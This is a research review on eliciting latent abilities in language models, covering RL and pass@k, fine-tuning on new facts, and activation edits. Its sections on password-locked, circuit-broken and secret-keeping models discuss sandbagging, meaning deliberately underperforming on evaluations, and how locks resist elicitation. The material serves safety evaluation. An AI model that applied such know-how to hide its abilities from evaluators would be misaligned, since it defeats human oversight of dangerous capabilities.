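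Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models before and after reinforcement learning. On tests of maths, programming and reasoning about images, the trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate for a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

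Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's written reasoning for the 25 GSM8K problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programming tests are also very hard to pass by guessing. Some of the base models' solutions to hard contest problems included the kind of reflection that people associate with reasoning models. A base model might therefore backtrack occasionally without steering, although Ward and colleagues could not make their base model backtrack with a harvested vector.

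By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model however many attempts the models were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, while current reinforcement learning remains limited to what the base model can do. This fits the revised hybrid experiment, in which steering recovered much more of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning than for distilled ones. Steering may also have recovered less for distilled models because Venhoff and colleagues fitted their vectors to reasoning traces of at most 2,048 tokens, and distilled models can write much longer ones.

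In theory, reinforcement learning could extend what a model can solve by building on its rare successes. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why it often fails to do so. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

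Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, as happens on problems the model can't yet solve, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Cai and colleagues tried to get around this with three rounds of training. In each round, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them. They chose 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to them, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

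Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models across five models and three maths tests, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts, but failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

The result shows that training that includes reinforcement learning can extend the set of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do this alone, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Ordinary reinforcement learning did raise pass@256 for one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, from 12.2% to 36.7% on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. Luck may also have contributed to some of the 226 cases. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60%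 chance of failing 256 times in a row, and would often succeed if it tried again.

Pass@k also depends on how researchers run the model, which is a more serious difficulty. In the curriculum study, Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME problems before training, with 256 attempts per problem. Shen and colleagues ran a model of the same name in its reasoning mode, and it solved 70% on average with one attempt per problem. The two studies may have used different versions, prompts or limits on answer length. Whatever the reason, failing 256 times under one set-up is weak evidence that a model's weights lack the ability to solve a problem.

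## Can edits recover abilities that researchers have deliberately hidden?

To distinguish a missing ability from a failed attempt to elicit one, researchers can build test models that they know contain a particular ability or secret. If a method then fails to bring it out, the method is at fault.

This work also matters in practice because developers test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does worse on a test than it could, would look safer than it is.

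### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. The models learned to imitate a strong model's answers when a training prompt included the password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For example, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote code like the one-billion-parameter Pythia unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers trained other models to hide abilities in maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

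The password contains no information about how to program, so a model that programs well when given it must have the ability in its weights. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

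They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one group of problems usually unlocked others too, even when each group had its own password.

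Poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, worked less well. However many the researchers used, the locked models often remained well short of what they could do with the password. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability without any demonstrations. It did worse on maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia, which is so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to reward.

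### *The Elicitation Game*

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models. They also used circuit-breaking to build a more resistant kind of model, training it to push its activations away from their original values when the password is absent.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining methods helped, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it. The models had the ability throughout, so steering clearly failed to bring out something in the weights.

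Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, later got a very different result with another activation edit. It sets an activation's position along a direction, whatever that position was before:

h ← h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here v is the unit vector from the average locked activation to the average activation with the password, h·v is the activation's current position along v, and t* is the average position with the password.

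In Qwen2.5-1.5B, locked activations were at about −28 and unlocked ones at about +68. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around 60% of the way, at about +31. Someone who tried only weaker edits would have concluded that steering didn't work.

Le and colleagues blame the earlier failure partly on adding a vector to the activation instead of setting the activation's position. But adding a vector of length 96 would move an average locked activation to the same place as setting its position would. The strength of the edit and the choice of layers may therefore matter more than whether the edit adds a vector or sets a position.

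In one study of eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, editing activations at five layers closed 94 to 101% of the accuracy gap between locked and unlocked models, and fine-tuning closed 90 to 103%. On the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, the edit closed 99% and 94% of the gap for two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. Edits along random directions did almost nothing.

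The edit can't have supplied the answers, because it was the same for every test question. Le and colleagues also locked models on pairs of subjects, computed the direction from questions on one subject and tested it on the other. The direction closed 91 to 98% of the gap on average, depending on model size. A direction computed from grade-school science questions can hardly contain the answers to a specialist biology test.

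### Where an edit has to act

An edit can also fail because it acts at the wrong layer. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain this with a simple account in which early layers of a locked model write a signal to underperform into the residual stream, and a later layer reads that signal when selecting an answer. On this account, an edit made too early fails because later layers write the signal again, and an edit made too late fails because the model has already selected a wrong answer.

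Editing activations at a single layer closed at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs on models that researchers had locked by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In one locked version of Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, an edit at any single layer from 11 to 19 achieved this.

Editing activations never recovered the hidden abilities in 15 runs on circuit-broken models, although these models still answered well when given the password. Circuit-breaking changes the activations at every layer in a wide band, so later layers undo an edit made at any one layer. Le and colleagues found that even fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the performance gap on the circuit-broken models they built, so neither a failed edit nor failed fine-tuning proves that an ability is absent.

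A narrow test can also make an edit look better than it is. On a circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, Le and colleagues' edit seemed to close 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the figure for coherent answers was 35%.

### Activation Flow

These edits use activations recorded while the model is doing its best. Evaluators may have no such recordings for a model that sandbags. Tan and colleagues designed Activation Flow to work from questions with known answers:

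1. Give the locked model some four-choice questions and record its score for each option.
2. Set target scores that put the correct option 5 points above the best wrong one.
3. Find one vector x that moves the scores on all the questions towards their targets when added to the activations at one layer.
4. Average the resulting activations and compute a direction from the average locked activation to this new average. On new questions, set the position along that direction, as in Le and colleagues' edit.

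The third step starts with x at zero and makes 40 small updates:

x ← x + J⁺(s_target − s)

Here s contains the current scores for all the questions, and s_target is the next point on a straight path to the final targets. The matrix J records how much each score changes when x changes slightly, and J⁺, an approximate inverse of J, converts a desired change in scores into a change in x. The most successful version kept only the five directions that affect the scores most. Reaching the targets exactly led to overfitting: accuracy was 92% on the labelled questions but only 61% on new ones.

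With 40 labelled questions, the five-direction version raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85% across six locked models. Fine-tuning on the same questions raised it to 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%. The 40 labels contain at most 80 bits, and none of them answers a test question, so the improvement is good evidence that the ability came from the weights.

With very few labels, the method can teach the model something useless. After an edit made from one labelled question, a Qwen model chose that question's answer letter on 65 of 100 test questions.

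The successful directions were almost at right angles to the ones computed from runs with the password, so very different edits can unlock the same model. On two locked models, Activation Flow reached 72% and 82% accuracy, while the password-based direction did not exceed 3% at any layer. An evaluator who had tried only the password-based direction would have missed the ability.

### Models that keep a secret

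Researchers have also hidden facts. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the word game Taboo. Each version gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.

Asking the models directly for their secret word never worked. The researchers then applied each model's final readout step to a middle layer. Within ten prompts, the secret word ranked first for 35% of the models and in the top five for 75%. But a second language model that read only the hints guessed the word for 95% of them.

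*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of secret, the user's gender and an encoded instruction that the model follows without revealing it. Reading internal states usually helped a small auditing model guess the secret. Methods that used only text, such as having the secret-keeping model continue a partly written conversation, worked better and succeeded more than 90% of the time on the two new kinds. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and its activations may then contain little trace of the secret. Adding random noise to the activations was largely ineffective.

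The internal methods looked much better on the Taboo models in an earlier draft. The researchers had trained those models only on conversations about their secret, which left an unrealistically strong trace in the activations. They corrected this by adding unrelated chat to the training data.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The trained models identified 21% of the Taboo words, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal states. For encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

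However, training a reader on models that hide secrets can make it worse at revealing them. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained readers on the activations of models trained to hide a secret, expecting the readers to specialize. In the clearest case, a general reader output the secret word 94% of the time, while readers trained on a model with that same secret did so only 35% of the time. Probes could still decode the word inside these readers.

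### What failed elicitation shows

How much a failed edit should change an evaluator's mind depends on how models might hide abilities. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden ability, and a single-layer edit finds nothing. If all hidden abilities were like those in the 33 runs where Tan and colleagues' edit succeeded 28 times, the chance would fall to 13%. If half were instead like those in circuit-broken models, it would fall only to 37%. Even these figures give a failed edit too much weight, because Tan and colleagues computed their edit from runs in which the model was doing its best.

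Capability evaluations usually need to establish the most a model could do. A successful edit shows that the model can do at least that well, but a failed edit doesn't set an upper limit. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, evaluators who use fine-tuning to set an upper limit have to assume that the model underperforms during training as well as on the test, that training penalises underperformance, and that the penalty removes it. These assumptions can fail even if the model isn't sandbagging. For instance, a model may do a task best in a way that no human would demonstrate.

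In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to say which ones did. The second team judged only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them.

Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. Demonstrations from other tests did not work. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after training shows that the first score underestimated the model's ability, but not that the model was sandbagging. They recommend this kind of training before an evaluation, at least for now. Evaluators could also use activation edits as a check, raising their estimate of a model's ability if an edit succeeds but not lowering it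 much if the edit fails.

### Are artificial locks realistic?

An ability that researchers have trained a model to hide may be easier to recover than one that is naturally latent. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their models can follow a simple rule about the password, and the models were recently trained to use the hidden skill, which may make it easier to bring out. Fine-tuning also tends to make shallow changes that further training can easily reverse.

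To test the last point, they trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, using a toy task of applying functions to numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task before the lock, but still only a small number of demonstrations. This reasonably addresses the worry about shallow fine-tuning, though the models had only 18 million parameters and the lock still relied on a password.

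Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation, with no fixed password. Their edit closed 95 to 101% of the performance gap in three model families. But when they trained a model this way to write free-form answers instead of choosing a letter, in three of four runs no edit restored its performance without damaging its writing. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets that arise in ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model's activations and so be harder to find.

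A lock makes every answer depend on a single signal, so one edit can release them all. Facts that a model stores but can't recall may be different, since we have no reason to expect that one signal causes its failures to recall an author, a spouse and a record label. This may be why inference-time intervention raised Alpaca's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA by only about four points, while edits to locked models often recovered almost all of the hidden ability.

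## What happens when fine-tuning teaches facts that pretraining lacked?

Fine-tuning can change any weight in a model, so we can use it to see what happens when a model does learn new facts. By 2023, several researchers suspected that training a model to give answers it has no basis for would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

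### Known and unknown facts

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They took questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from a dataset built on Wikidata and put each one to the model with ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories:

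- Highly known: the most likely answer is right with every prompt (24% of the facts).
- Maybe known: it is right with some prompts but not others (23%).
- Weakly known: it is never right, but at least one random sample is (17%).
- Unknown: all 170 answers are wrong (36%).

A model may still store a fact that was labelled unknown. *Inside-Out*, by some of the same researchers, later found facts that a model seemed to store but did not state in 1,000 samples. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two models only on maybe-known facts and then sorted all the facts again. Most unknown facts stayed unknown, but about 3% in Qwen2-7B and about 8% in Llama-3 8B had become maybe known or highly known, although the training data did not contain them. Some of these changes are due to chance, since the sorting relies on random samples. Others may be facts that the model stored all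 along or could work out from what it knew.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its test accuracy was usually best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the training data contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

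accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the examples are known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones. The figure falls to 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown ones too.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown, with accuracy on highly known facts falling from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. When every example was highly known, that accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that the training data did not include. For example, learning where an obscure town is could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

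Training on maybe-known facts gave the best results. Accuracy on other maybe-known facts was 69.9% after this training, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. The test facts were not in the training data, so the model had probably become better at recalling what it already stored. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that fine-tuning teaches only style and format.

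### Learning new people and losing old ones

The training data of a model trained on the internet may include almost any real fact, so it is hard to be sure that pretraining lacked a particular one. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How do language models learn facts?* by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on sentences worded differently from the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by reciting.

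As soon as a model began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in it. This makes new people harder to learn, because training first has to undo the false confidence. For example, if 100 birthplaces are equally common, a model that spreads its probability evenly across them has a loss of 6.6 bits on a new person's birthplace. A model that gives 90% of its probability to one city picked at random has an average loss of nearly 10 bits.

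When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of new people, its knowledge of the people in its pretraining data collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Longer training eventually taught the model the new facts. Replay, which mixes biographies from pretraining into the fine-tuning data, helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people the model already knew caused no such loss.

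The researchers looked for where in the network the damage occurred. The patterns of attention to earlier tokens barely changed, and a much simpler network with one MLP layer and no attention showed the same kind of forgetting. The researchers conclude that the new facts mainly corrupt old ones stored in the MLP layers.

### Is it the training or the new facts?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, returned to real facts and newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and held back other highly known facts for testing. In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers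 trained only on known facts, accuracy on the held-out ones stayed high, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss.

They also tried changing only part of the network. The table shows accuracy at the end of training. The last row gives the result for self-distillation, a remedy explained below.

| What training changed | Training facts | New facts learned (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
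| All weights | Known and unknown | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All weights | Known only | – | 95.8 |
| MLP layers only | Known and unknown | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention only | Known and unknown | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | Known and unknown | 93.4 | 90.8 |

Training only the MLP layers taught nearly as many new facts as training the whole model, and did the same damage. Training only the attention layers taught the question format but almost no facts. These results fit Zucchet and colleagues' conclusion about where the damage occurs. They also show that a model can learn a task without learning the new facts in its examples.

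### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The model may learn to answer whether or not it knows, it may run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things. To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Half the experiments used names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the other half used random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new places, the name-like ones reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points.

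Lack of room in the model can't explain this, because a million facts about identifiers should take up about as much room. The researchers also replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. At 10,000 facts, the loss was 10.3 points for intact names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for identifiers. The loss was larger for the kinds of name that were more similar to real cities in the model's activations before fine-tuning.

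They explain the pattern by treating the network as a memory that links a subject's activation, its key, to the output direction of the answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

change in score = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the learning rate, k_new and k_old are the two keys, u_y is the output direction for y, u_a is the direction for the answer being taught, and ū is the average direction under the model's current predictions. Suppose the keys have length one and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 1. The score of "Greece" for Milan then rises by the overlap between the two keys, for example 0.7. If enough new facts raise that score, it exceeds the score of "Italy" for Milan.

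The theory gets the order right, but it fails if we simply plug in the reported similarities. In the theory, interference grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with an old fact. The average similarity to real cities was 0.45 for identifiers and 0.71 for invented names, so a million identifiers should interfere about 40 times as much as 10,000 names, but the identifiers did less damage than the names. Kaplan and colleagues say their account predicts only orderings, and similarity at the model's last layer may be a poor measure of the relevant overlap.

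A weaker form of the habit explanation could also still be true. A model could learn to guess about places with strange identifiers while relying on its knowledge for places with ordinary names. This habit would spread further if the new names looked more like real ones.

### Lost facts or facts that are harder to recall

Learning new facts may overwrite old ones or only disrupt their recall, in which case the old facts are still in the weights and could be brought out again. The strongest evidence on which of these happens comes from Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about 2,000 invented people through continued pretraining, which means more training on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of these people and 1,000 others who were not in its training data, and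 kept the other 1,000 from the original group for testing.

When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as a person's university, concerned people absent from the pretraining data, accuracy on that attribute for people in the test set fell by more than half. Adding questions about known people prevented much of this drop, even when most of the examples still concerned unknown people.

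Dang and colleagues then tried putting a few known facts at the very end of training, a method called KnownPatch. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the invented test people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the known facts in with the other examples worked less well. The late examples did not mention the test people, so they can't have retaught the facts about them. Those facts must have stayed in the weights, and the late examples made them easier to recall. A large part of the drop in accuracy in this experiment was therefore a failure to elicit knowledge the model still had.

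It is less clear whether this holds for the losses Kaplan and colleagues measured. Dang and colleagues normally trained for three passes, which was probably too few to learn most of the new facts, so their training may have overwritten less. Kaplan and colleagues say that some facts their models lost may only be harder to recall.

The findings on attention also conflict. Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown facts, the model's attention to the name in the question decreased, and that preventing large changes in attention reduced the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found hardly any change in attention. Each result could hold for the models tested, which differ greatly in size and training. Changes in the MLP layers also alter the inputs to later attention heads, so attention can shift even if the heads' own weights don't change.

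Training on known facts can also make recall worse. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16% to under 5%. With a training mixture that included unknown facts, it was about 14%. The safest conclusion is that fine-tuning can add thousands of facts, but doing so makes a model worse at recalling facts it knew well, whereas training on known facts does not. Recall of facts the model barely knew may decline in either case.

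### Ways to reduce the damage

The simplest remedies are to stop training before the model learns the unknown facts or to remove those facts from the data. Both protect what the model already knows but give up on teaching it anything new. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes through the data, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 38.8% to 61.8%, but the model answered only 55.6% of them. It therefore got about 34% of all questions right, fewer than without the replacement.

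Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while limiting the damage. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then continued with all the facts while penalising changes in the model's predictions:

total loss = loss on the training examples + λ · (difference from the saved copy's predictions)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on the held-out known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Methods that restrict weight changes left that accuracy at 84% or lower. Self-distillation also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, where it kept accuracy on known facts at about 95%, compared with 85 to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the attention mechanism did not protect these larger models unless training was limited to a single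 part of it.

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of isolated facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used 3,468 prompts and responses written by volunteers. They split each response into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B could recall them before fine-tuning. It could recall about 79% of the claims that required knowledge. Removing the rest from the training data made the fine-tuned model more reliable when it wrote 500 short biographies. False or unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4.

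In a controlled version, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims among the training claims that required knowledge. When all of these were known, 52% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported. When half or none were known, about 39% were. Half and none gave the same result, which doesn't fit the straight-line relation in the 2024 study. Much of the improvement came from refusals, as the model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 biographies, while the other two refused 13 and 4. It mostly refused when an ordinary fine-tuned model made things up about the same person, which suggests that it had become better at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

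### Repetition, rewording and continued pretraining

Even when fine-tuning doesn't damage old facts, a model can learn a text and still be unable to use the information in it. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its training data ended. After 40 passes through the articles, the model answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. The same method taught it tones of voice well enough that a second model matched 96% of its responses to the right tone.

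These two tests alone don't show that fine-tuning can bring out style but can't teach facts, because they differed in other ways. For example, a tone takes only about five bits to specify, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts. Zhao and colleagues ran about 4,000 more experiments to separate the effects of these differences. Facts written as questions and answers were much easier to learn than facts in articles, and numbers were harder to learn than categories. It made little difference whether the facts concerned the real world or a character the model was supposed to play.

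The number of different ways a fact is presented in training data can matter more than how often it appears. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023 with models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 9.7% when the training data had one biography per person and 96.6% when it had five, each worded differently and with its sentences in random order.

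The models in the first group could complete the sentences they had trained on, so the facts were in their weights. But no amount of fine-tuning made them answer questions about those facts. Probes suggested this was because a single biography left a person's attributes spread across the surrounding words, while varied biographies led a model to store them at the name. A fact can therefore be in a model's weights in a form that even fine-tuning can't bring out. Including questions about half the people in pretraining also solved the problem, and raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with one biography each.

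Rewording helps most when it explains the material in new ways. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, continued pretraining OLMo-2 7B on 36 new scientific papers, legal opinions and medical reports. Before this, the model correctly answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about facts in these documents. Repeating the originals raised its score to 37.2%, and adding nine paraphrases of each raised it to 37.5%. Replacing them with the same amount of text in the form of blog posts, textbook chapters and answers to questions raised it to 42.3%, but made the model worse at completing sentences based on the original text. Paraphrases helped more when each training step used less text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about their value.

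With enough varied text, continued pretraining can teach new material well. *Continually self-improving AI* notes that training directly on a small collection of documents is ineffective, and recommends generating a large, diverse set of texts from them. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for 265 stories. It trained Llama-3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of generated questions, answers and rewritten documents, roughly 400 times the length of the stories, and mixed in 10% general web text to limit forgetting. The trained model answered questions about the stories slightly better than the original model did when it could look up relevant passages. Larger models needed less text to match that look-up system. A 14-billion-parameter model needed about 102 times the length of the stories, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed 813 times.

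Facts also need repetition during ordinary pretraining, because a model starts to forget each one after training on it. *Train Once, Answer All* describes a 2025 pretraining experiment that repeatedly tested a model on invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the training data. The model learned them after the procedure had replaced 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the data.

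## Can an activation edit supply information the model never had?

Fine-tuning adds facts by changing the weights, which also makes the model lose some of what it already knew. The strong version of the claim is that an activation edit can never make a model state something that pretraining didn't supply. One good counterexample would refute this, and the clearest comes from a paper that sought a substitute for fine-tuning that uses fewer resources.

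### Random pairs stored in one direction

*ReFT* (2024) introduces LoReFT, an edit that gradient descent trains while the model's weights stay frozen. It rewrites part of an activation h:

h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of the matrix R are directions in activation space, all at right angles to each other. Rh gives the activation's current position along these directions, Wh + b gives its new position, and Rᵀ converts the difference back into a full-sized vector. The rest of the activation stays the same. Unlike a steering vector, this edit depends on h, so it can change the activations for different prompts in different ways.

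To test how much such an edit could memorise, the researchers removed W and limited the edit to one direction at one layer, applied only to the last token of the prompt. That left the direction and the number b, a total of 4,097 numbers for LLaMA-7B and 5,121 for LLaMA-13B. This smaller edit moves every activation to the same position along the direction. Le and colleagues used the same operation to unlock sandbagging models, but they computed the direction from the model's own activations, while the researchers here found it by gradient descent.

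The prompts were meaningless numbered labels such as "RAND#ID1->", and training paired each label with one random token. A single edit reliably stored up to 256 of these pairs, with near-perfect recall at layer 20 of the 13B model. The model could not have learned these pairings in pretraining.

An edit can move every activation to the same position along one direction and still produce 256 different answers, because the rest of the activation still carries the label and the amount the edit adds, b − Rh, varies from label to label. Gradient descent presumably finds a direction for which the frozen layers turn each edited activation into the right token.

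LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a token drawn uniformly at random from it carries about 15 bits, and 256 pairs carry about 3,800 bits. At 16 bits per number, the edit to the 13B model takes up about 82,000 bits, more than 20 times as many as the pairs carry.

In another test, a single edit had to make the model recite a long text after one short prompt. Both models could recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* perfectly, but only about 128 random tokens, and they did much worse on the book when its words were scrambled. The 128 random tokens carry about 1,900 bits. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would need about 31,000 bits, but the models had probably read *Alice* in pretraining and could predict much of it. The edit therefore had to store the random tokens, but it mostly elicited *Alice* from what the models had already learned.

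*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) similarly found that one trained vector at a model's input could hold up to 1,568 tokens of text. The amount depended on how predictable the text was to the model.

### Writing a fact into the activations

A table of random tokens is a very limited kind of knowledge, and the researchers tested it only with the exact prompts from training. In knowledge editing, the model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded. A common test, CounterFact, uses false statements about real subjects, such as that the footballer Megan Rapinoe plays tennis. The test is useful here because models are unlikely to have learned these statements in pretraining.

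REMEDI, a method that Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced, has the model read a sentence that states the new fact. It averages the activations over the words that describe the attribute, transforms the average, and adds it to the activation at the subject's name:

h_name ← h_name + W h_attribute + b

The researchers trained W and b on 5,000 examples about other subjects, so a new fact needs no further training.

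In one test, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options. Given only a first name, it was right 5% of the time, close to chance. When the edit added activations from a sentence of the person's biography, accuracy rose to 66%. GPT-J scored only 55% when the sentence was in its prompt instead, and 71% with both the sentence and the edit. The edit may have beaten the prompt because training probably fitted it to general relationships between biographies and occupations, but the information about each person came from the biography.

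On CounterFact, REMEDI made the new answer more likely than the old one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the prompt stated the new fact. An edit can also bring out false associations. When one edit changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J wrote that Euler was a composer born in Venice. The edit supplied the link to opera, but Venice presumably came from the model's weights, which associate opera with Italy.

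In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) edit activations at the model's last layer. They run the model on about 100 wordings of a question, then again with an added instruction to repeat a sentence containing the new answer. They fit a map, m(h) = Ah + b, that gives the first set of activations the average and spread of the second. They apply the map only to prompts that resemble the ones used to build it. On 2,000 CounterFact edits, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer 97.7% of the time for the original wording and 82.0% for paraphrases.

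They also tried ordinary steering, which adds the difference between the two averages, and got 91.1% and 40.7%. So even a vector made by subtraction, without gradient descent, can supply a fact the model never had if the prompts used to make it contain that fact.

### Stating a fact and reasoning from it

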